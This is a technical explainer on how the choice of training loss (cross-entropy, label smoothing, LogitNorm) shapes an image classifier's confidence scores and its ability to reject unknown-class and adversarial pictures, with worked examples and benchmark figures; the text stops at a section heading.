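# How the training loss affects an image classifier's ability to reject unknown and adversarial inputs

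## What does it mean for a classifier to reject an input?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. A network for CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs, learns from 50,000 pictures in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. The trained network assigns every picture to one of those ten classes, so it labels a photograph of an apple as one of them, such as bird or truck.

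A classifier that can reject inputs computes a confidence score for each picture and withholds the label when the score is low. It can then act cautiously or pass the case to a person, which Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues consider especially important for self-driving cars and medical diagnosis in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019). Researchers study this task as "out-of-distribution detection" and "open-set recognition". The confidence score comes from the network's output, which depends partly on the loss function, the formula that measures the network's errors during training. Two networks with the same design and training pictures but different losses can label ordinary pictures about equally well and still reject different pictures.

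### From picture to answer

Suppose a classifier has four classes: cat, dog, truck and ship. A picture enters the network as a grid of numbers for the colours of its pixels. Layer by layer, the network turns the grid into a shorter list of numbers called features (512 of them in ResNet-18, a widely used design). The last layer combines the features into one raw score, called a logit, for each class. For a photograph of a cat, the logits might be 5 for cat, 3 for dog, 0 for truck and −1 for ship. The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit, here cat.

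Logits can be any size, so most systems convert them with the softmax function, which produces positive numbers that sum to one. If zᵢ is the logit of class i, its softmax probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over all classes. For the cat photograph the exponentials are 148.4, 20.1, 1.0 and 0.4, which add up to 169.9. Dividing each by the total gives 0.874 for cat, 0.118 for dog, 0.006 for truck and 0.002 for ship.

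The largest of these numbers, 0.874, can serve as the confidence score. With a threshold of 0.7, the system accepts the picture and answers "cat". A less clear picture with logits of 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0 has a largest probability of only 0.51, so the system rejects it. Operators usually choose the threshold using only pictures of known classes, so that the system accepts a high share of them, typically 95%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a practical advantage, because nobody can collect the unknown pictures in advance.

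Softmax scores add up to one over the listed classes, whatever the picture shows, so a score of 0.874 for "cat" can't be taken as an 87% chance that the picture shows a cat. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. Even so, a randomly chosen digit scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time. Scores that are all far too high can still be used for rejection, as long as known pictures tend to score higher than the rest.

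### What a training loss does

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers, often millions of them, that start out random. The training loss is a single number that measures how bad the network's output is for a labelled picture. The training program calculates how fast the loss would change as each weight changes, and the list of these rates, one for each weight, is called the gradient. The program then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats these steps many thousands of times, a procedure called gradient descent.

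Gradient descent cannot use a loss that is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, even though its average over the training pictures is the error rate, which is what most users care about. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a picture "cat", and a small change to one weight raises the cat logit from 5 to 5.1. The answer is still "cat", so the loss stays at 0. For a misclassified picture, the loss stays at 1 until the change is large enough to make a different logit the highest. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, as Gomez, Wang and Tang explain in *Differentiable Zero-One Loss via Hypersimplex Projections* (2026). A slope of zero gives no direction in which to move, so gradient descent would remain stuck at its starting point, according to the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024). Another textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021),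 describes minimising this loss as NP-hard even for simple linear classifiers, meaning that researchers know of no efficient method that solves every case.

Practitioners therefore minimise a stand-in, or surrogate, that changes smoothly with the logits. *A margin-based replacement for cross-entropy loss* (Spratling and Schütt, 2025) calls cross-entropy the de facto standard. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct class. For the cat photograph, it is −log 0.874, or 0.135. When the cat logit rises to 5.1, the loss falls to 0.123, so gradient descent has a slope to follow even though the predicted class has not changed.

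Surrogate losses differ in how they treat inputs that are already classified correctly. Cross-entropy keeps shrinking as the correct logit's lead grows, but never reaches zero. The hinge loss, an older surrogate for two-class problems, is exactly zero once the lead reaches a fixed size. Accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, so the size of the lead doesn't affect it. Confidence scores also depend on the size of the logits and the gaps between them, so the choice of surrogate matters for rejection.

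Some training losses imitate the error rate more closely. Gomez and colleagues take a class's scores across a batch of pictures and replace them with the nearest list of numbers between 0 and 1 that adds up to the expected count of pictures in that class. They then measure the squared distance between these numbers and the true labels. They aimed to improve accuracy when training on large batches, not rejection.

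### Unknown classes, altered images and ordinary errors

The simplest failure is an ordinary error, such as labelling an unaltered picture of a cat "dog". The right label was available, so rejecting the picture is worse than labelling it correctly but better than labelling it wrongly. Hendrycks and Gimpel treat detecting such errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs as separate problems. Their CIFAR-10 classifier mislabelled about 5% of test pictures, and its top probability on those pictures averaged 80%. A correctly labelled picture had a higher top probability than a wrongly labelled one 93% of the time.

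When a picture comes from an unknown class, every label the classifier can assign is wrong, so rejection is the only correct response. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) define the problem formally in *Open-Set Recognition*. Test pictures come from both the known classes and classes absent from training. For each picture, the system must return probabilities over the known classes and a score for whether the picture belongs to any of them.

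An unknown picture is harder to reject the more it resembles the training data. Researchers call a picture in-distribution (ID) if it is of the kind and classes the network was trained on, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Near-OOD pictures closely resemble the training classes, while far-OOD pictures clearly don't. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, a photograph of a bottle is near-OOD and a handwritten digit is far-OOD.

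Spratling (2023), in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, argues that any picture outside the training set is in some sense out of distribution, so the important question is whether its class is known. A blurred photograph of a dog looks unlike the training pictures, but the correct answer is still "dog", and a rule that rejects pictures for looking unfamiliar would wrongly reject it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, counted blurred and restyled pictures of known classes as in-distribution in one version of their tests, and found this a significant challenge for every current approach.

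An adversarial example is an ordinary picture of a known class that an attacker has changed slightly so that the classifier misclassifies it while a person still sees the same object. Researchers limit the size of the change. For CIFAR-10, a common limit is 8/255, which means that each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8. Spratling generates these pictures with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks.

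Researchers disagree about what a classifier should do with an adversarial picture. The picture's true class is one the classifier knows, so the ideal response is the correct label. Yet under some measures of robustness, rejecting an altered picture is never an error. Spratling objects that this lets a classifier score well by rejecting many pictures whose alterations people cannot see. He prefers to judge a rejection by whether the label would have been wrong. That seems the better test, since the purpose of rejection is to prevent wrong answers. Adversarial pictures also pose a problem that pictures of unknown classes do not, because an attacker who knows the rejection rule can search for changes that produce both a wrong label and a high confidence score.

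### Four ways to score confidence

The largest softmax output is only one possible score. The table below gives four common scores, defined so that a higher value means the picture is more likely to be a known input. The third column shows the scores computed from the cat photograph's logits, and the fourth shows them after subtracting 4 from each logit.

| Score | Formula | Logits 5, 3, 0, −1 | Logits 1, −1, −4, −5 |
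|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | maxᵢ pᵢ | 0.874 | 0.874 |
| Maximum logit score (MLS) | maxᵢ zᵢ | 5 | 1 |
| Energy score | log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) | 5.14 | 1.14 |
| Nearest-neighbour score | −(distance to the k-th nearest training picture, measured between features) | does not use logits | does not use logits |

The maximum softmax probability (MSP), the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed, depends only on the differences between logits, so subtracting 4 from every logit leaves it unchanged. The same subtraction lowers the maximum logit score (MLS) and the energy score by 4, because they also depend on the overall level of the logits.

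That level can help distinguish known inputs from unknown ones. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) compares a CIFAR-10 classifier's scores for two pictures, one from CIFAR-10 and one of a house number. The softmax confidences are almost the same, at 1.0 and 0.99, but the energy scores are 11.19 and 7.11, far enough apart to set a threshold between them. The paper explains this by showing that the logarithm of the MSP equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. (For the cat photograph, 5 − 5.135 = −0.135, which is the logarithm of 0.874.) Both quantities tend to be higher for known pictures, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of that difference. The paper defines "energy" as the negative of the score in the table, and its general formula divides the logits by a constant, called the temperature, before taking the exponential. The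 table sets the temperature to 1.

Hendrycks and colleagues arrived at the MLS for a different reason. When a classifier has hundreds of classes, many look alike, and softmax splits the probability among the similar ones. A familiar picture may then have a low MSP only because its exact class is hard to determine. On Places365, which has 365 classes of scenes, switching from MSP to MLS raised the chance that a known picture outscores an unknown one from 76% to about 86%, averaged over five sets of unknown images. On CIFAR-10, which has ten fairly distinct classes, the chance rose from 90.08% to 90.22%.

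*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticises the MLS for discarding every logit except the largest, and concludes that a softmax score with a temperature generally separates known from unknown pictures better. In the broad comparison by Zhang and colleagues, neither MSP nor MLS is consistently better. MSP is slightly ahead for near-OOD pictures on CIFAR-10 (88.03% against 87.52%), while MLS leads for far-OOD pictures on ImageNet-1K, a collection with 1,000 classes (89.57% against 85.23%).

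The nearest-neighbour score is computed from the network's features instead of its logits. Sun and colleagues store the feature vector of every training picture, scaled to length one. For a new picture, they compute the distance to each stored vector and take the k-th smallest, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100. They reject the picture if this distance is large. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) uses a simpler variant for one of its networks, taking the distance to the single nearest training picture. The training loss affects the score only through the features. Sun and colleagues found that plain distances between the features of a standard classifier work poorly, but that the method succeeds when the features are scaled and trained to form compact groups.

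### Measuring rejection

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Researchers normally compute it with rejection switched off. To measure rejection, they mostly report two other numbers.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen known picture has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen unknown one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. FPR95 (false positive rate at 95%) is the share of unknown pictures that the system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known pictures. A lower FPR95 is better.

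Both are easy to work out by hand for a small example. Here are invented confidence scores for two classifiers, each tested on five known and five unknown pictures.

| | Known pictures | Unknown pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.98, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.55 | 0.75, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.40 |
| Classifier B | 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85 | 0.99, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 |

Five known and five unknown pictures make 25 pairs. For classifier A, the top four known pictures each score higher than all five unknown pictures, which accounts for 20 pairs. The fifth known picture, at 0.55, scores higher than only the unknown picture at 0.40. The known picture therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, so AUROC is 84%. To accept at least 95% of the five known pictures, the system has to accept all five, so the threshold drops to 0.55. Four of the five unknown pictures score above that, so FPR95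 is 80%.

For classifier B, every known picture scores higher than four of the five unknown ones and lower than the fifth, which scores 0.99. The known picture therefore has the higher score in 20 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 80%. Only one unknown picture scores above the threshold of 0.85, so FPR95 is 20%. Classifier A has a better AUROC than B but a much worse FPR95, because a single known picture with a low score lowered its threshold. AUROC takes every possible threshold into account, whereas FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring 5% of the known pictures.

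Real classifiers show the same pattern. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, tested a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with ordinary cross-entropy on images of house numbers. Its AUROC was high, at 93.48%, but its FPR95 was 50.33%, so about half of the house numbers would have received a label such as "bird" or "truck". The two measures can also rank real methods differently. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues on house numbers, MSP has the better AUROC (91.89% against 90.96%), but the energy score has the better FPR95 (35.59% against 48.49%).

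Papers differ in which pictures they count as "positive". Wei and colleagues count known pictures as positive, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues count unknown pictures as positive, so their figure is the share of known pictures that the system wrongly rejects when it correctly rejects 95% of the unknown ones. The two figures can't be compared directly, but AUROC is the same either way.

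Spratling objects that FPR95 uses a separate threshold for each set of unknown pictures, which no deployed system could do. This objection is fair when the unknown pictures are used to set the threshold, but not when the known pictures are, because one threshold then serves for every test. Spratling also objects that neither AUROC nor FPR95 measures whether the accepted pictures are labelled correctly, which is true whichever pictures are used to set the threshold. A classifier that rejected unknown pictures perfectly and labelled everything else at random would get the best possible score on both measures. Spratling's detection accuracy rate instead counts the pictures that the system either accepts and labels correctly or rejects when its label would have been wrong.

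Classifiers that label known classes more accurately also tend to be better at rejecting unknown ones. Vaze and colleagues trained three methods on standard datasets and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on known classes and AUROC for rejecting unknown classes. The correlation was weaker across a wide range of network designs on ImageNet, at 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones.

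### The usual test sets

Much of the evidence on rejecting unknown classes comes from OpenOOD, a public benchmark. In its current protocol, by Zhang and colleagues, a researcher trains a network on one dataset, then tests it on held-out images from that dataset mixed with images from others. The researcher averages AUROC separately over the near-OOD and far-OOD datasets.

For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD pictures come from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 different classes, and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The far-OOD pictures are handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), surface textures (Textures) and scenes (Places365). CIFAR-100 is tested against the same sets, except that CIFAR-10 replaces CIFAR-100 as a near-OOD set. ImageNet-200 is a larger test, with 200 classes of everyday photographs from ImageNet-1K. Its near-OOD sets are SSB-hard, which covers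 980 other ImageNet categories, and NINCO, which contains 5,879 hand-selected pictures. Its far-OOD sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

For the protocol, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 TinyImageNet pictures that overlapped with the CIFAR collections, because a classifier would otherwise have been penalized for accepting a real cat. They also set aside separate unknown pictures for tuning, because earlier researchers had often tuned their methods on the test pictures, which can make results look better than they are.

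"Near" and "far" mean slightly different things for the CIFAR collections and ImageNet. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues sorted the unknown sets by content. They found this hard to do with ImageNet's many varied classes, so they sorted those unknown sets by how well existing methods detected them. A gap between near-OOD and far-OOD results on ImageNet-200 is therefore partly a result of the sorting method.

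## Why does cross-entropy make a classifier overconfident?

A classifier is overconfident when its top softmax probability is higher than its actual chance of being right. The digit classifier that gave random noise an average confidence of 91% is an extreme case, since no digit label could have been right. Cross-entropy encourages overconfidence because a higher probability for the correct class always lowers the loss, even when the network already classifies the picture correctly. Overconfidence may not make unknown pictures harder to reject, however, because rejection depends on how the scores of different pictures compare.

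### A gradient that never reaches zero

Substituting the softmax formula into cross-entropy gives, for a picture whose correct class is y,

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Raising the correct logit lowers the first term by the same amount. Raising any logit zᵢ increases the second term at the rate exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is the softmax probability pᵢ. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is therefore

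∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − tᵢ

where tᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Researchers call this list of zeros and a single one the "one-hot label", so the gradient is the softmax output minus the one-hot label. For the cat photograph with logits 5, 3, 0 and −1, the slopes are −0.126, 0.118, 0.006 and 0.002. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so it pushes the cat logit up and the others down, and the push on "dog" is about 20 times as strong as the push on "truck".

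The gradient is zero only if the correct class has a probability of exactly 1. Exponentials are always positive, so every other class has some probability as long as the logits are finite. Suppose a classifier has ten classes and the correct logit is 5 above the other nine, which are all equal. The correct class has a probability of 1/(1 + 9e⁻⁵), or 0.943, and the loss is 0.059. Doubling all the logits leaves the prediction unchanged but raises the probability to 0.9996 and cuts the loss to about 0.0004. The gradient for the correct logit also shrinks, from −0.057 to −0.0004, so the logit grows more slowly but doesn't stop growing.

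*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) gave an early description of this problem, warning that it makes a network "too confident about its predictions". Its remedy, label smoothing, replaces the one-hot label with a less extreme target. With 1,000 classes and a smoothing level of 0.1, the target probability is 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each of the others. The loss is then lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by log 9,001, or about 9.1, and any larger lead increases the loss. The endless push towards larger leads therefore comes from setting the target at exactly 1. On ImageNet, label smoothing reduced the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points, but the paper did not test rejection.

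### How the logits grow during training

Wei and colleagues analyse this growth by treating a picture's logits as a vector, with a length (the square root of the sum of their squares) and a direction. They prove two propositions about multiplying all the logits by a constant s greater than 1:

- The predicted class does not change, because the largest logit is still the largest.
- The softmax probability of the predicted class rises or stays the same. Every other logit falls further behind the largest one, or stays level if it was tied.

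Lengthening the logit vector lowers the loss on a correctly classified training picture but can raise it on a misclassified one. Doubling the cat photograph's logits cuts its loss from 0.135 to 0.018, but if the photograph had shown a dog, the same doubling would have raised the loss from 2.14 to 4.02. A few confident mistakes in the training set can therefore limit the growth of the logits, but a large network often ends training with almost no such mistakes.

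Wei and colleagues found that the average logit length of a network trained on CIFAR-10 increased during training, both for CIFAR-10 pictures and for pictures of house numbers, which were unknown to the network. By the end, the averages were 12.80 and 10.91, respectively. The same weights process every picture, so changes that lengthen the logits of known pictures can also lengthen those of unknown ones.

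Long logits only partly explain poor rejection, however. Wei and colleagues also trained a network with a penalty on logit length, which reduced the average length to 1.90 for known pictures and 1.74 for house numbers. Rejection became worse, with AUROC on house numbers falling from 93.48% to 71.87% and FPR95 rising from 50.33% to 62.02%. The known pictures' logits had been 17% longer than those of the house numbers, but with the penalty they were only 9% longer. The penalty also made the network harder to train, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length. It does show that shorter logits are not enough if those of known and unknown pictures shrink together. LogitNorm, the remedy Wei and colleagues propose, instead removes the effect of length from the loss.

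### When a wrong answer costs less than a right one

Spratling and Schütt point out a different oddity with the four sets of logits in the table. The first class is correct in every set.

| Logits | Lead over closest rival | Answer | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | right | 1.04 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0, −0.1 | 0.3 | right | 1.02 |
| 0.6, 0.5, 0, −0.7 | 0.1 | right | 1.00 |
| 0.6, 0.7, 0, −3.5 | −0.1 | wrong | 0.98 |

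The correct class loses its lead from top to bottom, and in the last row the classifier gives the wrong answer. Yet the loss falls at every step. The reason is clearer when cross-entropy is written in terms of the gaps between logits:

L = log(1 + Σ exp(zᵢ − z_y)), summed over the wrong classes

Whether the classifier answers correctly depends only on the strongest rival to the correct class, but the loss adds up contributions from all the rivals. In the first row, each of the three rivals contributes 0.607, for a total of 1.82. In the last row, the contributions are 1.105, 0.549 and 0.017, which total only 1.67. The last row has a lower loss despite its wrong answer because the fourth logit has been pushed down to −3.5.

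This can happen only when the network is unsure. If the answer is wrong, the correct class has a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least log 2, or 0.69, and any picture with a lower loss is classified correctly. In the last row, the slopes are −0.626, 0.414, 0.206 and 0.006, so training still raises the correct class's logit, and it lowers the logit of the most probable wrong class the most. The oddity shows that cross-entropy is an imperfect measure of how good an answer is, but it matters mostly for difficult pictures and early in training. It has little to do with the growth of logits on pictures the network already classifies correctly.

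### Cross-entropy as a margin method

Cross-entropy tends to produce large margins, as do margin losses such as the hinge loss, which are a natural response to this growth. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved this for cross-entropy in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, for linear classifiers, which compute each logit as a weighted sum of the inputs.

Their result requires the training data to be linearly separable, meaning that some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. It applies to ordinary gradient descent with a small enough fixed step, from any starting point and without any penalty on the size of the weights. For almost every such dataset with several classes, the weights for class k after t steps are

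w_k(t) = ŵ_k log t + a bounded remainder

The weights ŵ_k are the smallest that put the correct logit at least 1 above every other logit on every training example, which makes them the solution of a multi-class support vector machine. During training, the classifier's weights keep growing in proportion to log t, while their direction approaches that of ŵ_k, which gives the largest margin for weights of a given length.

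The examples with the smallest leads determine this direction. In a two-class problem, the slope of the loss is 0.119 for a training example with a lead of 2 and 0.018 for one with a lead of 4, so the first has about 7 times as much influence on the next step. If the weights double in size, the leads become 4 and 8, and the ratio rises to about 54. As training continues, nearly all of the gradient comes from the examples closest to being misclassified, and gradient descent turns the weights to increase their leads.

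The direction of the weights changes very slowly. After t steps, its distance from the maximum-margin direction is roughly proportional to 1/log t, so halving the distance that remains after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also says that late in training the weights mostly grow and their direction changes slowly.

Soudry and colleagues also trained an image network on CIFAR-10 for far longer than usual. An epoch is one pass through the training images. The validation images are images of known classes held out from training.

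| Epoch | 50 | 400 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of last layer's weights | 13.6 | 20.3 | 27.54 |
| Training loss | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.00003 |
| Training error | 4% | 0.07% | 0% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.18 |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% |

With further training, the network made fewer mistakes but became more overconfident. Larger weights made it more confident in its remaining errors, and cross-entropy penalises confident errors heavily, so the validation loss more than doubled. The experiment included no unknown images, so it didn't test how well the network rejects them.

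The maximum-margin result depends on how quickly the loss approaches zero as the lead grows. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) showed that the result holds for a large family of losses that fall faster than any power of the lead, including cross-entropy, but not for losses that fall more slowly. The result also depends on the training method. In a small test by Soudry and colleagues, Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, settled on a different direction.

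For deep networks, the theorem applies directly only in special cases, such as when the features entering the last layer have stopped changing and are linearly separable. The logits also stay finite in practice because practitioners stop training after a set number of epochs and usually add weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Still, the theorem shows that cross-entropy can produce margins too. A clearer difference is that cross-entropy keeps increasing the logits even after the margin is large enough for a margin loss to stop changing the network.

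### Does high confidence spoil the ranking?

Spratling and Schütt argue that a network trained towards extreme confidence on every training image will probably be highly confident on all other images too, and so will have trouble telling known classes from unknown ones. But if training raised every confidence score without changing the order of the scores, AUROC would stay the same, and so would FPR95 once the operator reset the threshold.

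With two classes, multiplying all logits by the same positive number has exactly this effect. The MSP is then

MSP = 1 / (1 + exp(−|z₁ − z₂|))

Doubling the logits of every picture doubles every gap between z₁ and z₂, so the picture with the widest gap still has the highest score.

With three or more classes, rescaling the logits can change how pictures rank by MSP. Suppose picture A has logits 5, 4 and 0, and picture B has logits 1.5, 0 and 0. Their MSPs are 0.73 and 0.69, so A ranks higher. Doubling the logits changes the MSPs to 0.88 and 0.91, so B ranks higher. When the logits are small, B's two lower classes together receive more probability than A's two lower classes. When the logits are large, the gap between the top two logits matters most, and B's gap is wider. Rescaling can therefore help or harm the ranking, depending on the pictures.

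Average confidence is also a poor guide to ranking in real classifiers. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to two classifiers, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on CIFAR-100. Both had an average top probability of 77% on the noise, but AUROC was 97% for the first and 88% for the second.

When logits are very large, rounding can still destroy the ranking. In the 32-bit arithmetic that many networks use, the top probability rounds to exactly 1 once the largest logit leads the others by about 17, so all known and unknown pictures beyond that point are tied. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) calls this saturation and suggests a higher softmax temperature, which a user can set without retraining.

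Pearce and colleagues also estimated how much saturation and other causes contribute to poor rejection. They trained ResNet-18 networks on five datasets (handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and tested each network on images from the other four. A softmax-based score gave an average AUROC of 88.4%, and they attributed none of the 11.6-point shortfall from a perfect score to saturation.

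To divide up the rest, they replaced the softmax score with an estimate of how common a picture's features are among the training pictures. This raised AUROC to 92.6%, so they attributed 4.2 points to the softmax, which gives high confidence to some unfamiliar features and low confidence to some ambiguous known pictures. They attributed the remaining 7.4 points to overlap, where the features of known and unknown pictures are too similar for any score based on them to separate. This split assumes that their estimate was accurate. A better estimate would attribute more of the points to the softmax and fewer to overlap.

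If feature overlap is the larger problem, the loss may affect rejection more through the features it produces than through the size of the logits. Rescaling a trained network's logits can't separate features that already overlap, but training with a different loss might.

There is also evidence that networks are usually less confident on unfamiliar images. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets with three losses, including cross-entropy. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs usually moved towards the best constant guess, which is the best output a network could give without using the input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, that guess is the share of each class in the training set, or 10% per class for CIFAR-10. They traced this to the later layers, where unfamiliar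 inputs produced weaker signals, so the network's fixed constants had more influence on the output.

Pearce and colleagues found a similar result in a network trained on handwritten digits shrunk to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels. They fed it more than 100 million random images, and the ones it classified most confidently contained visible traces of digits. Wei and colleagues' measurement of slightly shorter logit vectors for house numbers is consistent with this. Cross-entropy makes networks more confident on unknown pictures than they should be, but usually less confident than on known ones. Kang and colleagues note that adversarial inputs are an exception.

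### Confidence far from the training data

Some overconfidence has little to do with the loss. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a theorem about networks such as ResNet-18 that are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The theorem also covers leaky ReLU units, which scale down negative inputs instead of setting them to zero, and the usual convolutional, residual and pooling layers.

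A network of this kind divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant:

f(x) = Vx + a

Each row of the matrix V belongs to one class and gives the effect of every pixel on that class's logit. The theorem assumes that no region's matrix has two identical rows. Under this assumption, for almost every input x, the softmax probability of some class on the scaled input αx tends to 1 as α goes to infinity.

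The proof relies on there being finitely many regions, each of them convex. As α grows, the scaled input therefore eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and every logit then changes at a constant rate. For almost every x, one class's logit has the highest rate, so its lead over the others grows without limit and the probability of that class approaches 1.

The result assumes nothing about the training loss. It holds for any weights that meet the condition on V, which the researchers consider very weak, so replacing cross-entropy would not normally avoid the problem. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature doesn't avoid it either, because the lead still grows without limit. The researchers conclude that a full solution requires a different architecture. They prove that radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance to stored training points, give nearly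 equal probabilities to all classes far from the training data.

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and α therefore cannot grow without limit. Pearce and colleagues add that unfamiliar images do not normally arise from brightening a picture beyond that range. To test images within the range, Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise by the smallest α that gave 99.9% confidence, then brought the pixel values back into the valid range. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the median α was 8.1, and 99.9% of the resulting images still had a confidence above 95%. These are high-contrast noise images, so the test provides little evidence about photographs of unknown objects, but it does show that limiting the pixel range is not enough to prevent extreme confidence.

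Hein and colleagues reduced overconfidence with ACET, which keeps cross-entropy for the training pictures and also trains on noise images. For each noise image, the training program searches nearby for the version with the highest confidence and adds a penalty on that confidence to the loss. In the scaling test on CIFAR-10, the share of valid images above 95% confidence fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. Scaling without the pixel limit could still produce high confidence.

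ACET had mixed results on real unknown pictures. For the CIFAR-10 network, AUROC on house numbers rose from 85.0% to 98.1%, but on CIFAR-100 pictures, which look much more like the training classes, it fell from 85.6% to 85.2%. The improvement on house numbers can't be attributed to the new loss alone, because ACET trains on noise images that were not used to train the standard network.

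## How does LogitNorm change the loss, and what did it gain?

LogitNorm, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds one step to cross-entropy. Before the softmax, it divides each picture's logits by the length of the logit vector and by a small constant, the temperature. Making the vector longer then doesn't lower the loss, which removes the main reason it grows under cross-entropy. In the 2022 tests, networks trained with LogitNorm accepted far fewer unknown pictures than those trained with cross-entropy. Researchers disagree about whether the improvement comes from the division by length or the low temperature.

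### From logits to loss

For a picture with logits z and correct class y, the LogitNorm loss is

L = −log [ exp(z_y / (τ‖z‖)) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / (τ‖z‖)) ]

where τ is the temperature and ‖z‖ is the length of the logit vector. The table works through the cat photograph from earlier, at a temperature of 0.04.

| Step | Cat | Dog | Truck | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 5 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Divided by their length, 5.92 | 0.845 | 0.507 | 0 | −0.169 |
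| Divided by 0.04 | 21.13 | 12.68 | 0 | −4.23 |
| Softmax | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |

The loss is −log 0.9998, or about 0.0002, compared with 0.135 for ordinary cross-entropy. If the photograph had shown a dog, the loss would have been 8.45 with LogitNorm and 2.14 with cross-entropy. At this temperature, LogitNorm gives a much lower loss than cross-entropy for a clear right answer and a much higher one for a clear wrong answer.

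The two divisions are equivalent to dividing once by τ‖z‖, which is 0.237 for this photograph. Wei and colleagues therefore describe LogitNorm as cross-entropy with a temperature that depends on the input. A picture with a longer logit vector gets a higher temperature, which exactly cancels the extra length.

### A gradient that turns the logits without stretching them

Doubling the cat photograph's logits to 10, 6, 0 and −2 also doubles their length, so the second row of the table stays the same and so does the loss. In general, L(sz) = L(z) for any positive number s. Since the loss doesn't change with s, its derivative with respect to s is zero. At s = 1, this gives

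Σᵢ zᵢ ∂L/∂zᵢ = 0

The left-hand side is the dot product of the logit vector and the gradient. A dot product of zero means the two are perpendicular, so the gradient can turn the logit vector but has no component along it.

The gradient itself is

∂L/∂zᵢ = [(pᵢ − tᵢ) − c ẑᵢ] / (τ‖z‖), with c = Σⱼ (pⱼ − tⱼ) ẑⱼ

Here ẑ is the logit vector divided by its length, p is the softmax output in the last row of the table, and t is the one-hot label. The term pᵢ − tᵢ has the same form as the cross-entropy gradient. Subtracting c ẑᵢ removes the component of p − t along the logit vector.

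For the cat photograph, the slopes are −0.00064, 0.00106, 0 and −0.00005. Multiplying each by its logit gives −0.00322, 0.00317, 0 and 0.00005, which add up to zero. The slope for "ship" is negative, so gradient descent raises that logit slightly towards zero, whereas cross-entropy would lower it further. A large negative logit for a class that is already unlikely makes the vector longer, and dividing by that length then shrinks the gap between the cat and dog logits.

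Earlier research on normalised vectors found the same geometry. *Deep Metric Learning with Spherical Embedding* (2020) proves that the gradient is perpendicular to the vector for a family of losses that compare pictures by the angle between their feature vectors. *Heated-Up Softmax Embedding* (2018) notes that the gradient is also inversely proportional to the vector's length, as in the formula above for logits.

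Making a picture's logits longer doesn't by itself lower its loss. Their length can still change during training, even though the gradient is perpendicular to them, because a weight update made for one picture also alters the logits of others.

### Why the temperature has to be small

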